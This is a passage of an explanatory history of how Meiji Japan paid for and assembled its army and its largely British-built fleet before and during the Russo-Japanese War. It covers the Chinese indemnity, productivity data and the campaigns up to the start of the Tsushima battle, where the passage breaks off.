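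Military orders were a less reliable help. Some private ventures depended on them completely. The businessman Ōkura Kihachirō gave up a plan to make steel pipes because the navy would not promise to buy them. Shibaura began as a supplier of military goods, but the navy stopped buying its products once naval factories could make them, and the company had to move into electrical machinery. Ohno adds that the big factories imported most of their machines and made the rest themselves, so small firms got few orders from them at this time.

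Nobody in this debate has measured the costs and benefits on one scale. Even Henry Rosovsky, one of the economists Yamamura criticizes, wrote that military demand "must have been a tremendous stimulus" to heavy industry, but he admitted that its effect was impossible to measure. The timing suggests a partial answer. Silk and cotton, Japan's main exports before 1905, owed little to arsenals. Private machinery and shipbuilding owed much more, but they grew mostly after 1905, and in 1912 private firms still used far less mechanical power per worker than the arsenals. So Yamamura's argument explains Japan's industry in the 1910s and 1920s better than it explains how the country could afford to fight Russia.

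### Income and productivity

*How did Japan catch-up with the West* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2025) uses revised estimates of Japan's national income to compare it with the leading economies. The economist Angus Maddison had earlier started from Japan's known income in 1990 and worked backwards using growth rates that were too high, which made Japan look poorer in 1874 than it was. The revised estimate of income per head for that year is 34 percent higher.

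| | 1874 | 1890 | 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head (dollars at 1990 prices, adjusted for price differences between countries) | 1,013 | 1,166 | 1,467 |
| As a share of the United Kingdom's | 29.9% | 29.1% | 32.5% |
| As a share of the United States' | 41.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| As a share of the average of 12 West European countries | 44.5% | 44.3% | 43.5% |

Japan's income per head grew by about 1.1 percent a year between 1874 and 1909. Japan began to gain on Britain only after 1890, and by 1909 its income per head as a share of Britain's was less than three percentage points higher than in 1874. When Russia made peace in 1905, the average Japanese was therefore still earning about a third of what the average Briton earned. Japan fell further behind the United States, which was growing unusually fast and overtaking Britain.

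The slow average hides faster change in some parts of the economy:

| Output per worker as a share of the United Kingdom's | 1890/91 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 35% | 44% |
| Mining and manufacturing | 11% | 21% |
| Transport, communications, gas, electricity and water | 7% | 36% |
| Trade and other services | 43% | 44% |
| Whole economy | 19% | 24% |

Japanese industry nearly doubled its productivity relative to Britain's but still reached only a fifth of the British level. This roughly agrees with Clark's finding that Japanese cotton workers did about a quarter as much as British ones. Japanese farming was closer to Britain's productivity, but most British workers had moved into more productive work. Farming employed only 16 percent of them, compared with 62 percent of Japanese workers in 1890.

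Tang (2013), in *A Tale of Two SICs*, found a similar mixture when he compared Japan with the United States at an earlier stage. New manufacturing industries did not appear relatively sooner in Japan, and some appeared later. Once they existed, they expanded quickly, as the cotton mills had after 1883, and took less time than in the United States to reach half a percent of manufacturing capital. The result weakens when Tang sets the threshold higher.

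Broadberry and colleagues also estimate how much of the growth came from machines and buildings. They use a standard equation:

growth of output per worker = *α* × growth of capital per worker + growth of efficiency

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and efficiency is the growth that remains after counting the extra capital. From 1891 to 1920, output per Japanese worker grew by 2.50 percent a year. Extra capital accounted for 1.42 points of this and greater efficiency for 1.08. The period includes the First World War boom, so the rates before 1905 were probably lower.

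In 1891 a Japanese worker had only 11 percent as much capital as a British one. Broadberry and colleagues attribute this to poverty, since Britain had used little capital when it was as poor. Some other historians think that Japan found its own way to industrialize, with many skilled workers and little machinery. The explanation matters for followers because they can copy a method from a book or an engineer at low cost, but have to pay for every spindle and furnace. Japan had to save or borrow that money with an income a third of Britain's.

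### Low wages and exports

Japan sold cotton yarn abroad despite its low productivity, because its wages were lower still. In 1901 a Japanese industrial worker produced 16.6 percent as much as a British one and earned 11.1 percent as much, measured against the price of factory goods. Labour cost per unit is the wage divided by output per worker, so it was about a third lower in Japan than in Britain (11.1 / 16.6 = 0.67).

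This advantage would have disappeared if wages had caught up with productivity. Japanese industrial wages rose by almost 18 percent between 1901 and 1911 on this measure, while British ones fell slightly, but Japanese productivity rose enough to keep the ratio at about two thirds. Odaka partly attributes the low pay to the employment of so many women. Low wages also help explain how the industries closest to British patents could expand their exports while still far less productive than their British competitors.

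Even so, Japan supplied only 1.6 percent of the world's exports of manufactured goods in 1899 and 2.5 percent in 1913, when Britain still supplied 31.8 percent.

### Matching an economy and matching a force

Russia was much easier to catch than Britain. Revised estimates put Japan's income per head in 1870 at 988 dollars, against Maddison's 943 for Russia. Maddison's older figure for Japan was 737, more than a fifth below Russia's. Because the 988 and 943 come from different sets of estimates, they support rough equality but not a Japanese lead. They also predate the rapid growth of Russian industry in the 1890s. Still, neither country was rich relative to the other when they went to war in 1904.

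Russia had about three times as many people as Japan, however, so at equal incomes its economy was about three times as large. Japan had no prospect of matching that, but to fight in Korea and Manchuria it needed to match only the force that Russia could bring there.

Suppose a leader's economy is worth 300 and a follower's is worth 100, and each spends 5 percent on its armed forces. The leader then has 15 to spend and the follower has 5. If the leader has to divide its forces equally among three distant frontiers, it has 5 at each. The follower can match it at one frontier by putting all 5 there.

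The follower doesn't need to be able to make its own weapons either, if someone will sell them and it earns enough foreign money to pay. Raising output per worker to the leader's level takes decades, but a foreign shipyard can deliver a battleship in a few years. Japan's silk reelers and cotton spinners earned some of the foreign money long before its steelworks could have supplied armour for the ships. But military equality lasts only until the leader can move forces from its other frontiers, and in a long war the larger economy can also replace more of its losses.

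## The war with China and the fleet bought in Europe

In the summer of 1894 the Japanese navy had no modern battleships. When war with Russia began in February 1904 it had six, all from British shipyards, and money from China had paid for most of the expansion.

### The war of 1894 to 1895

Japan and China fought over Korea, whose kings paid tribute to the Qing emperor. Japan's leaders did not want a strong power to control a peninsula so close to their coast. In 1894 the Korean king asked China for troops to put down a peasant rebellion. Japan sent a larger force, refused to withdraw it, and seized the royal palace in Seoul in July. It declared war on 1 August.

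China looked stronger at sea because its northern fleet had two German-built battleships of more than 7,000 tons, *Dingyuan* and *Zhenyuan*, and Japan had nothing as large. To counter them, Louis-Émile Bertin, the Japanese navy's French designer, had given three cruisers one enormous gun each, but these guns fired only a few rounds in battle. Faster cruisers with lighter, quick-firing guns did most of the damage. In mid-September 1894 the army took Pyongyang and the navy beat the northern fleet off the mouth of the Yalu River. In November the army captured Port Arthur, at the tip of the Liaodong peninsula, where its soldiers massacred Chinese prisoners and civilians. The last of the northern fleet surrendered at Weihaiwei in February 1895, and Japan took *Zhenyuan* into its own navy.

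In the Treaty of Shimonoseki, signed on 17 April 1895, China recognized Korea's independence, gave up Taiwan and the Liaodong peninsula, and promised to pay 200 million taels of silver. Six days later Russia, Germany and France told Japan to return the peninsula. Japan could not fight all three and gave way on 5 May, in exchange for another 30 million taels. In 1898 Russia leased the southern end of the peninsula and made Port Arthur a base for its fleet. *MIKASA (Build of Mikasa)*, by the museum aboard the battleship *Mikasa*, presents the naval programme as Japan's answer to this humiliation and to the Russian threat.

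### Where the indemnity went

Japan negotiated to receive the whole indemnity in British currency, about £37.8 million. With interest and investment returns, it came to some 364 million yen, about three times the annual national budget, according to Nagaoka's *Indemnity Consideration in Japanese Financial Policy After Sino-Japanese War of 1894-95* (1981). China borrowed in Europe to pay it, and Russia was among the main lenders. The money allowed Japan to adopt the gold standard in 1897 and was already in the currency British shipbuilders wanted.

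The forced return of Liaodong seems to have changed opinion about how to spend the indemnity. In April 1895 Ōkuma Shigenobu, then an opposition leader, argued against using it for warships and new army divisions, because an indemnity comes only once whereas ships and soldiers cost money every year. A colleague in his party wanted to spend it on universities and a world exposition. By July a member of the upper house had proposed spending 39 percent of it on military expansion, and in November an economist wrote that half or more should go to that purpose. Business groups mostly wanted the government to repay its war bonds, but they pressed for this only when trade was slack.

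Nagaoka also records what the government did with the money:

| Use | Million yen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the navy | 139.3 | 39% |
| Costs of the war with China | 79.0 | 22% |
| Expansion of the army | 56.8 | 16% |
| Fund for replacing warships and torpedo boats | 30.0 | 8% |
| Imperial household | 20.0 | 6% |
| Funds for education and disasters | 20.0 | 6% |
| Administration of Taiwan | 12.0 | 3% |
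| Other, including the steelworks at Yawata | 3.8 | 1% |

About 85 percent of the indemnity went to past, present or future wars. The steelworks received only 0.6 million yen from it, roughly a seventh of the plant's first budget, and government bonds covered the rest.

Between 1896 and 1905 Japan spent 313 million yen enlarging its forces, and the indemnity paid for 62.6 percent of this. Ōkuma had been right about the running costs. The government introduced a national business tax and a registration duty to meet these costs, raised the tax on brewing and took more from its tobacco monopoly.

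Without the indemnity, Japan could probably have afforded only a smaller fleet, or the same fleet some years later. It could borrow at home, and during the war with China investors offered 76 million yen for a first bond issue of 30 million and 90 million for a second of 50 million. But the government had asked officials and bankers to present buying the bonds as a patriotic duty, and the two issues together raised less than half of what the indemnity gave the armed forces for expansion. Taxpayers would also have had to pay interest on any further loans.

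### Six battleships and six armoured cruisers

In 1904 the largest warships, called capital ships, were battleships and armoured cruisers. A battleship carried four 12-inch guns and the thickest armour. An armoured cruiser was faster, with thinner armour and usually 8-inch guns. Japan planned for six of each. Historians call this programme the Six-Six Fleet and credit it largely to Yamamoto Gonnohyōe, an admiral who became navy minister in 1898.

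Two of the battleships, *Fuji* and *Yashima*, were funded before the war. Parliament had refused to pay for them until 1893, when the emperor offered part of his household's income. The other ten ships were part of the expansion after the war.

| Ship | Type | Builder | Country | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fuji* | Battleship | Thames Ironworks | Britain | 1897 |
| *Yashima* | Battleship | Armstrong | Britain | 1897 |
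| *Shikishima* | Battleship | Thames Ironworks | Britain | January 1900 |
| *Asahi* | Battleship | John Brown | Britain | April 1900 |
| *Hatsuse* | Battleship | Armstrong | Britain | January 1901 |
| *Mikasa* | Battleship | Vickers | Britain | March 1902 |
| *Asama* | Armoured cruiser | Armstrong | Britain | March 1899 |
| *Tokiwa* | Armoured cruiser | Armstrong | Britain | May 1899 |
| *Yakumo* | Armoured cruiser | Vulcan | Germany | June 1900 |
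| *Azuma* | Armoured cruiser | Ateliers et Chantiers de la Loire | France | July 1900 |
| *Izumo* | Armoured cruiser | Armstrong | Britain | September 1900 |
| *Iwate* | Armoured cruiser | Armstrong | Britain | March 1901 |

According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, the navy minister justified the size of the new battleships by arguing that ships of 15,000 tons were too big for the Suez Canal. An enemy with equal ships would have to send them round Africa, finding coal on the way, to waters where Russia had no dock able to repair them. Japan therefore needed to match only the fleet that a European power could keep in East Asia. The war largely went this way, although Russia did eventually send its newest battleships round the Cape.

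The navy wanted the ships to fight in a single line, so it ordered similar armament from different countries. All six cruisers had four 8-inch guns. The two from Germany and France had twelve 6-inch guns, as Japan had specified, while the four from Armstrong's yard at Elswick, near Newcastle, had fourteen. Fred Jane writes in *The Imperial Japanese Navy* (1904) that Elswick added the extra guns "at its own discretion". Jane was a British naval writer, and his many friends among Japanese officers helped him with the book.

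The purchase of the battleship *Mikasa* shows how quickly money could close a naval gap. The navy ordered her in September 1898 from Vickers, at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. The yard began construction in January 1899, launched her in November 1900 and delivered her on 1 March 1902, less than three and a half years after the order. She cost about £880,000 excluding her guns, or nearly 9 million yen, roughly a sixteenth of what the navy received from the indemnity. She displaced 15,140 tons, carried four 12-inch and fourteen 6-inch guns, and reached 18.6 knots on her trials.

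*Mikasa*, Japan's newest battleship, matched the quality of the newest ships in the leading navy, Britain's. Brown's *The Russo-Japanese War*, a British naval architect's study of the technical lessons the Royal Navy drew from that war, describes her as generally similar to *Formidable*, whose class entered British service at about the same time, but with thicker armour on her turrets. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The World's Oldest Battleship* compares her with Britain's older *Majestic* class, which dated from 1895 and from which her design developed, and finds her a little faster, with stronger armour and two more 6-inch guns. However, Japan had only six battleships, while Britain had several times as many.

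According to Weapons and Warfare, the designers made room for the extra guns by reducing the coal supply and the crew's comfort. This suited a navy that expected to fight near its own ports, but not one that had to patrol the world, as Britain's did.

### What Japan could build in 1904

The newest cruisers from Japanese yards, *Niitaka* and *Tsushima*, were designed and built entirely in Japan. They displaced 3,420 tons each, less than a quarter of *Mikasa*'s weight, and had an armoured deck but no armour on their sides. Jane thought them sound but saw nothing new in them except the choice of guns. The largest warship a Japanese yard had completed was still *Hashidate*, one of Bertin's cruisers, at about 4,200 tons. Japanese yards also built torpedo boats and destroyers. According to Brown, their first destroyer design was a mixture of the British types the navy had bought from the Yarrow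 and Thornycroft yards. Japan had no submarines when the war began.

Japan therefore could not replace a capital ship, and in May 1904 mines sank *Hatsuse* and *Yashima* on the same day. The navy had two larger battleships, *Katori* and *Kashima*, on order in Britain, but British law forbade shipbuilders to deliver warships to a country at war with a friendly power. They arrived in 1906, after the war had ended. The first armoured cruiser built in Japan, *Tsukuba*, was built at the Kure naval arsenal and entered service in January 1907. At 13,750 tons, she was more than three times as large as *Hashidate*, so Japanese yards learned fast once the war gave them a reason to build large ships, although they already had many years of experience repairing foreign-built ones.

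Japan's engineers and dockyards could at least keep the imported ships working. Without this absorptive capacity, the ships would have lost some of their speed. On blockade duty the crews steamed at only 6 or 7 knots to spare the engines. They burned Japanese coal where they could and saved the better Welsh coal for battle, because the navy feared that Russian cruisers would stop deliveries from Wales. Japanese ships began to go into dock in December 1904, some months before Tsushima. The Russian ships that had sailed from the Baltic reached Tsushima with fouled hulls, which Brown thinks slowed them by about three knots.

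The army depended less on foreign suppliers than the navy did. Its best-known German adviser, Major Jakob Meckel, taught at the staff college from 1885 to 1888. He trained officers in German planning methods, and his advice shaped the change from fixed garrisons to divisions that could fight abroad. Japanese designers had been adapting European rifles since 1880, when the army introduced a single-shot weapon by Murata Tsuneyoshi that drew on French and Dutch models. Most front-line infantry in 1904 carried the Type 30 of 1897, a 6.5-millimetre rifle with a five-round magazine, designed under Arisaka Nariakira and made at the Tokyo arsenal. The Osaka arsenal made heavy guns, including the eighteen 11-inch howitzers that shelled the Russian ships trapped in Port Arthur in December 1904. It is uncertain how much damage the howitzers did. According to British reports, most of the shells exploded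 but caused little damage below deck, while according to a German account, many failed to explode. The Russians also scuttled several of the ships themselves.

### Why the shipbuilders sold

Britain alone had several private yards that could build a battleship, and Japan ordered its six battleships from four of them. British law let these firms sell warships abroad in peacetime. Yards in Germany, France, Italy and the United States also competed for Japanese contracts, so a refusal by one country would mostly have moved the work to another. Japan probably also had diplomatic reasons for ordering from Germany and France, two of the three powers that had forced it out of Liaodong.

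Competition also gave the yards a reason to offer their best work. *The Japanese Fleet*, an 1898 New Zealand newspaper item on Papers Past, repeats a claim that English yards were building better ships for Japan than for England. Judging by *Mikasa*, the claim was exaggerated, but it would have been good advertising. The trade journal *The Engineer* wrote that the guns Elswick planned for *Kashima* in 1904 would be the most powerful 12-inch guns yet made.

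The same firms sold to Japan's enemies. Vulcan, at Stettin on the Baltic, had built *Dingyuan* and *Zhenyuan* for China, and it then built *Yakumo* for Japan and the cruiser *Bogatyr* for Russia. Russia also bought a battleship and a cruiser from an American yard. Buying abroad therefore gave Japan no advantage over a rival that could pay as much, but Japan gained by ordering early and choosing ships that matched each other.

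The British government had other reasons to allow these sales. Russia and France, allied since the early 1890s, were Britain's main naval rivals, and Russia was expanding towards northern China, where Britain traded heavily. A stronger Japan would make that expansion harder, and six battleships so far from Britain did not threaten the Royal Navy.

British help with training went back much further. In 1873 Commander Archibald Douglas took a mission of 34 British officers and men to the naval academy in Tokyo. Tōgō Heihachirō, who commanded the fleet in 1904, spent most of the 1870s studying in England. The Royal Navy would not accept him as a cadet, so he trained on *Worcester*, a school ship for merchant officers. The Japanese navy sent a crew to Britain to take over each new battleship, and the men got to know the ship before sailing her home.

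By late 1903 Japan and Russia both expected war and were looking for ships that were nearly ready. Argentina and Chile had agreed to limit their navies and had warships to sell. Britain bought two battleships that British yards were finishing for Chile, mainly to keep them from Russia. Japan paid about £1.5 million for two armoured cruisers that the Ansaldo yard in Genoa had built for Argentina, which Russia had also wanted. Renamed *Nisshin* and *Kasuga*, they reached Japan with crews under British officers about a week after the fighting began, bringing its total of armoured cruisers to eight. Jane considered the two ships the most heavily armed of their size in the world.

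### The Anglo-Japanese Alliance

Britain and Japan signed an alliance in London on 30 January 1902. They declared that they wanted to preserve the independence of China and Korea. Each recognized the other's right to defend its interests, which for Britain were mainly in China and for Japan were in China and, "in a peculiar degree", in Korea.

If Britain or Japan went to war with a single power over these interests, the other would stay neutral and try to keep third countries out. If a second power joined the enemy, the other ally would enter the war and fight alongside its partner. The agreement was to last five years. In secret notes, the two governments also agreed that their navies would cooperate in peacetime and let each other's ships use their docks and coal.

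Britain thus promised to fight only if France, or any other power, joined Russia against Japan. This removed the danger that had forced Japan to give up Liaodong in 1895, when it faced three powers at once. Japan could now plan for a war against Russia alone, and its planners had sized the fleet to fight an enemy of about Russia's strength.

The Japanese navy had ordered all twelve ships of the programme by the end of 1898, more than three years before the alliance with Britain, and had received eleven of them by the time it was signed. The alliance therefore cannot explain why Britain sold Japan its fleet. This timing suggests that the sales came from commerce and British tolerance, and that the fleet then made Japan an ally worth having. The alliance later let Britain see closely how its ships performed, as Captain William Pakenham and other British officers sailed with the Japanese fleet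 during the war with Russia and sent home detailed reports.

### Explosives and fuses

Japan bought these ships but developed some of their munitions itself. The naval engineer Shimose Masachika developed the explosive that filled most of their shells, and the naval officer Ijuin Gorō designed the fuse that set it off. Shimose powder was mainly picric acid, like its British equivalent, lyddite. It burst shells into many tiny fragments, far more violently than the black powder in older shells.

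An armour-piercing shell has to go through the plate before it explodes, so its filling must not explode on impact and its fuse must detonate it after a slight delay. The fillings and fuses in Japanese shells did not do this reliably. At the Battle of the Yellow Sea, on 10 August 1904, Japanese shells exploded too early and destroyed three of the fleet's own 12-inch guns. At least ten Japanese shells hit Russian armour 6 inches thick or more that day, and none went through.

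The navy blamed the fuse and redesigned the fuse's protection against the heat and shock of firing. At Tsushima, in May 1905, no 12-inch armour-piercing shell burst in the gun, but a shell of another type wrecked one of *Mikasa*'s barrels. Japanese shells still burst as soon as they touched anything, even a handrail or the wires that held up a funnel. Brown doubts that any of them pierced thick armour during the war.

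Japanese shellfire disabled most of the Russian battleships at Tsushima, mainly by starting fires. Brown thinks black powder was almost certainly responsible, because it sets things alight better than Shimose's picric acid explosive, which writers have often credited. The Japanese navy had issued powder-filled shells before the battle, perhaps up to three quarters of each ship's supply, though nobody knows the exact number. Vladimir Semenoff, a Russian officer who survived both Tsushima and the battle of 10 August, wrote that the shells at Tsushima spread a liquid fire he had not seen in the earlier battle, which fits this explanation. Shimose shells probably helped too, since their splinters killed men fighting the fires and cut their hoses.

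Russian shells were worse. Of the 105 that hit Japanese ships at Tsushima, 36 failed to explode. Japan's weapons therefore only had to be better than Russia's. A navy with reliable shells would have been a much harder opponent, but Britain's lyddite shells had the same defect, and the Admiralty failed to notice it in the reports from Japan.

The torpedoes, mostly made in Europe, were a greater disappointment. The Japanese fired about 350 in the war and scored about a dozen hits, nearly all on ships that were at anchor or already crippled.

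### Wireless

The Japanese navy began research on wireless telegraphy in 1899, three years after Guglielmo Marconi applied for his first patent. It adopted its first set, the Type 34, in 1901 and an improved Type 36 in 1903, both numbered by the year of the Meiji reign. JACAR's *The Battle of Tsushima and Okinoshima* (2025), by Japan's online archive of official documents, reports that the navy installed the Type 36 on its ships and at important lookout stations on the coast. The destroyers' sets had a range of about 60 miles.

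Early on 27 May 1905 *Shinano Maru*, a converted merchant ship on patrol, used wireless to report smoke and then the Russian fleet. Tōgō's main force left its anchorage on the Korean coast in time to meet the Russians that afternoon. Of all the equipment Japan developed itself, wireless has the clearest record of success. Finding the enemy also depended on a network of lookout towers and undersea cables. A Danish company had owned the cables between Japan and Korea, and the navy laid its own because it did not want to rely on a foreign firm in wartime.

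### Rangefinders

The navy bought its rangefinders from Barr and Stroud of Glasgow. The instrument was a horizontal tube 4 feet 6 inches long, with an opening at each end. An observer saw the target through both openings at once and turned a control until the two images lined up. The small angle between the two lines of sight then gave the distance:

distance = length of the tube / angle

The angle shrinks as the target moves away, so the same mistake by the observer causes a larger error in the reading, four times as large when the distance doubles. For a tube 1.5 yards long, an error of one second of arc (a 3,600th of a degree) changes the reading by about 40 yards at a distance of 3,500 yards and about 160 yards at 7,000.

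According to Brown, the instruments were inaccurate at the ranges used in the war and easily went out of adjustment. Pakenham thought that even a perfect instrument would help only with the opening shots, because individual guns varied so much, and that gunners then had to correct their aim by watching where shells fell. Brown thinks Pakenham was mistaken, though many officers probably agreed with him at the time. William Sims, an American gunnery expert, found that the Japanese scored hits only when the distance between the fleets was changing slowly.

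The ships also had Barr and Stroud transmitters, a British invention that sent the range electrically from the conning tower (the armoured command post) to the guns. Japan adopted them more readily than Britain, where the Admiralty opposed them because it expected them to break down in action. In the war they worked well on every ship except *Nisshin*.

Russia's Baltic Fleet also had Barr and Stroud rangefinders, which it received shortly before it sailed and tested off Madagascar on the way. When its ships measured the distance to the same target, their readings ranged from 7,300 to 11,000 metres, and nobody corrected the instruments. The Japanese gunners had used theirs for longer, had already fought a fleet action, and had officers who made them rest their eyes before a battle.

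## The war of 1904 to 1905 and how Japan paid for it

By the end of 1902 Japan had a fleet that could fight Russia's squadron in East Asia, and Britain had promised to join a war between the two if France sided with Russia. Japan also had a dispute with Russia over Korea and Manchuria that diplomacy was not settling.

### The quarrel over Manchuria and Korea

Russia sent troops into Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1900 during the Boxer Rebellion, an anti-foreign uprising. In 1902 it promised to withdraw them in stages, but it stopped partway. Russia had also gained influence in Korea, largely because of Japan's own conduct there. In 1895 Miura Gorō, the Japanese minister in Seoul, plotted the murder of Queen Min, who had resisted Japanese control. Her husband, King Gojong, took refuge in the Russian legation and formed a government that relied on Russian money and military support.

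Japan's ministers at first wanted Russia to recognize Japan's authority in Korea in return for Japan accepting Russia's control of Manchuria, according to the historian Kawai Atsushi on the website Nippon.com. Talks began in August 1903, but Russia offered less than this and asked for a neutral zone across northern Korea. It also began to build a base there, which turned Japanese opinion firmly towards war. Kawai partly blames the newspapers, most of which took a warlike tone to sell more copies and did not report that foreign observers expected Russia to win. The government did not publicize the two countries' relative strength either.

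### A plan for a short war

The emperor, the cabinet and the commanders all knew Japan could not defeat Russia if Russia used its full strength. The military therefore planned for a war of about a year. The navy would make a surprise attack on the Russian squadron at Port Arthur, so that transports could carry the army safely to the mainland. The army would strike at Liaoyang, a railway town in southern Manchuria, before Russian reinforcements arrived. Japan's leaders hoped Russia would then lose interest in fighting for a distant territory. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan’s Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, they assumed that warships from the Baltic could not reach Port Arthur before October 1904.

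The British naval historian Julian Corbett later used Japan as an example of how an island country can fight a limited war against a much larger enemy. If the country controls the sea, it can take territory near its own coast and hold it without conquering the enemy's homeland.

The plan depended on the difference between the forces Russia had and those it had in East Asia. In round numbers:

| At the start of the war | Russia | Japan |
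|---|---|---|
| Population | 140 million | 46 million |
| Peacetime army | More than 1 million | Under 200,000 |
| Soldiers within reach of the fighting | About 100,000, plus railway guards | Most of the army, a few days away by sea |
| Battleships in East Asia | 7 | 6 |
| Armoured cruisers in East Asia | 4 | 6, and 8 from mid-February |

Russia had more battleships in the Baltic, but they would have to sail halfway round the world. It also had some in the Black Sea, but an international convention closed the Turkish straits to them. Russia's soldiers already in Manchuria were scattered and disorganized, according to Weapons and Warfare's *On the eve of the Russo–Japanese War, Russian land forces*.

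### The Trans-Siberian Railway

Russian reinforcements travelled on the Trans-Siberian Railway, a single track several thousand miles long. On most of it, eastbound trains had to wait in sidings for westbound trains to pass. The line had a gap at Lake Baikal, where cliffs made it difficult to build along the southern shore. Russia had bought a huge train ferry from Britain and carried it in pieces to the lake instead of completing that section, according to EBSCO's reference article on the railway.

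Lake Baikal freezes in winter, so in February 1904 workers laid rails across the ice. New Zealand Times' *The Trans-Siberian Line* (1904) reported that a locomotive fell through. In April a Russian minister said the line round the lake would not be ready until August, according to Star (Christchurch)'s *The Baikal Railway* (1904), and it opened in September. Far Outliers' *Trans-Siberian Railway to 1916* (2016), a post on a history blog, treats the gap in the line as the reason Japan attacked when it did. It was probably one reason among several, because Japan's advantage at sea was also temporary.

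Weapons and Warfare puts the railway's capacity at 40,000 men a month, but its other figures suggest a much lower average in the first year. Six army corps of 28,000 riflemen each came from European Russia during 1904, or 168,000 men, about 16,000 a month. The trains also had to carry replacements, guns, shells and food. The figure of 40,000 is therefore best taken as the rate the line reached once it was working well. The explorer Fridtjof Nansen noted in *Through Siberia* that the war showed the need for a second track.

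### The attack on Port Arthur and the siege

Japan broke off relations on 6 February 1904. On the night of 8 February, two days before the formal declaration of war, its destroyers fired torpedoes at the Russian ships anchored outside Port Arthur. Few of them were on full alert, and many sailors were ashore in the town's bars, according to the history series Real Time History. Admiral Tōgō kept his battleships at a distance because he could not replace them. The torpedoes damaged two battleships and a cruiser but sank nothing. The Russian squadron mostly stayed in harbour afterwards, which allowed the Japanese army to land in Korea. The army defeated a smaller Russian force at the Yalu River on 1 May and cut off Port Arthur by land before the end of the month.

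Russia's commanders disagreed about how to respond. General Aleksei Kuropatkin, who led the army in Manchuria, wanted to retreat and wait for reinforcements from Europe. Admiral Yevgeny Alekseyev, the tsar's viceroy in the Far East, wanted to stand and fight, and he had more influence. In June Kuropatkin sent a corps south to relieve Port Arthur, and the Japanese defeated it.

The Russian ships tried to escape to Vladivostok on 10 August but failed, and most returned to Port Arthur. While they remained there, Tōgō had to keep his fleet at sea to watch them. If they survived until the Baltic ships came, Russia would have far more battleships than Japan. The navy therefore asked the army to capture the port.

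General Nogi Maresuke tried to storm Port Arthur in August 1904 and lost more than 15,000 men within a week. His troops then spent months digging trenches and tunnels towards the concrete forts. On 5 December they took 203 Metre Hill, from which observers could direct howitzer fire at the ships in the harbour. The garrison surrendered on 2 January 1905.

### Liaoyang and Mukden

The siege kept Nogi's army away from Liaoyang, where the other Japanese armies attacked late in August 1904. The Russians had more men and held much of their line, but Kuropatkin feared for the railway behind him and retreated. Japan had won the battle its plan depended on, but had not destroyed the Russian army. Russia kept fighting, and in October Kuropatkin attacked along the Sha River, lost about twice as many men as the Japanese and dug in for the winter.

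Port Arthur's surrender allowed Nogi to bring his army north. In February and March 1905 almost 600,000 men fought around Mukden, now Shenyang. Nogi's troops marched round the western end of the Russian line towards the railway. Kuropatkin had sent reserves to the eastern end and had to bring them back. After more than two weeks of fighting, he retreated again. The Japanese took the city, but they had too few men and too little ammunition to pursue him.

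Historians' figures differ, particularly for the Russians, so these are approximate:

| Battle | Forces | Japanese losses | Russian losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaoyang, August–September 1904 | Japan 125,000, Russia 158,000 | 23,000 killed and wounded | 18,000 |
| Siege of Port Arthur, August 1904–January 1905 | Japan 100,000, with many replacements; Russia 45,000 | 58,000 killed and wounded | 31,000 killed and wounded; the rest captured |
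| Mukden, February–March 1905 | Japan 260,000, Russia 310,000 | 70,000 to 75,000 killed and wounded | 90,000, including prisoners |
| Tsushima, May 1905 | Japan 96 vessels, Russia 38 | 117 killed, 583 wounded | 4,830 killed, 5,907 captured |

Kawai gives 70,000 Japanese "fatalities" at Mukden. That figure must include the wounded, because he puts Japan's deaths from battle and disease in the whole war at almost 90,000.

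### The Baltic Fleet's voyage

Vice Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky took command of the Baltic reinforcements in May 1904 but did not sail until 15 October. Many people doubted that he would reach Asia, because Russia had no bases on the way where he could load coal. JACAR's *The “Skirmishing” Ahead of the Battle of Tsushima* (2025) reports that the king of Italy told a Japanese diplomat in December that he expected Russia to recall the fleet.

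A week after sailing, the Russians mistook British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them, killing two fishermen and nearly starting a war with Britain. They also hit some of their own ships. Russia kept the fleet at Vigo, in Spain, until the crisis eased. The larger ships then sailed round Africa, while the others took the Suez Canal and met them in Madagascar.

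Britain's refusal to supply the Russian fleet with coal in its colonies probably helped Japan more than any refusal to let the fleet through the Suez Canal, which Kawai counts among the causes of Japan's victory. Part of the fleet did pass through the canal. Rozhestvensky, the fleet's commander, depended on a German shipping company for coal, and the company's captains became reluctant to go further for fear of Japanese attack. Port Arthur had also surrendered, so the fleet no longer had a squadron to join. The fleet waited in Madagascar until mid-March for more ships.

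Japanese diplomats tried to track the fleet throughout its voyage. Before it sailed, they sent home at least two false reports, one of its departure and one of a long postponement. At Vigo an embassy clerk obtained photographs of the warships through the American consul. The legation in Paris proposed sending a Norwegian spy to Madagascar, and he seems to have gone. In April a British journalist, Alfred Cunningham, saw the fleet at Cam Ranh Bay in French Indochina and told the Japanese consul in Hong Kong. The news often reached Tokyo several days late, but the navy knew by 17 May that the fleet had left Indochina.

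### The battle of Tsushima

Rozhestvensky wanted to reach Vladivostok without fighting. He could go round the Pacific side of Japan, through the strait between its two northern islands, or past the island of Tsushima, between Japan and Korea. He chose the Tsushima route because it was the shortest. Early on 27 May 1905 a Japanese patrol ship saw the lights of a Russian hospital ship at the rear of the fleet and raised the alarm by wireless.

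Rozhestvensky had eight battleships and three smaller coastal ships that some accounts also count as battleships. Four of the eight battleships were new, but HistoryNet's account of the battle describes their crews as new and badly trained. Tōgō had only four battleships left, but he also had eight armoured cruisers.

Togo met the Russians at about two in the afternoon. Scientific American's *With the Baltic Fleet at Tsushima*, published in 1906, summarizes the notes of a witness on one of the Russian ships. The witness put the Japanese speed at 16 knots and the Russian at 9, which meant the Japanese could travel about 2,400 yards farther every ten minutes. Rozhestvensky could go no faster without abandoning his supply ships.

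Tōgō led his line across the Russian course, turned to pass the Russians in the opposite direction, and then reversed course to steam in the same direction as them. His ships made this last turn in succession, each at the point where the one ahead had turned. This was risky because for about a quarter of an hour the Russians could aim at one fixed point, and ships that had already turned blocked the fire of those behind them. The Russian gunners did too little damage to stop the turn.

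After the turn, Tōgō used his fleet's speed to curve across the front of the Russian column, a maneuver called crossing the T. A battleship had two 12-inch guns at the front and two at the back, so it could fire all four when side-on to the enemy but only the front pair when approaching bow-first. The leading Russian ships also blocked the fire of those behind them. The fleets opened fire at 6,000 to 7,500 yards, depending on the account.

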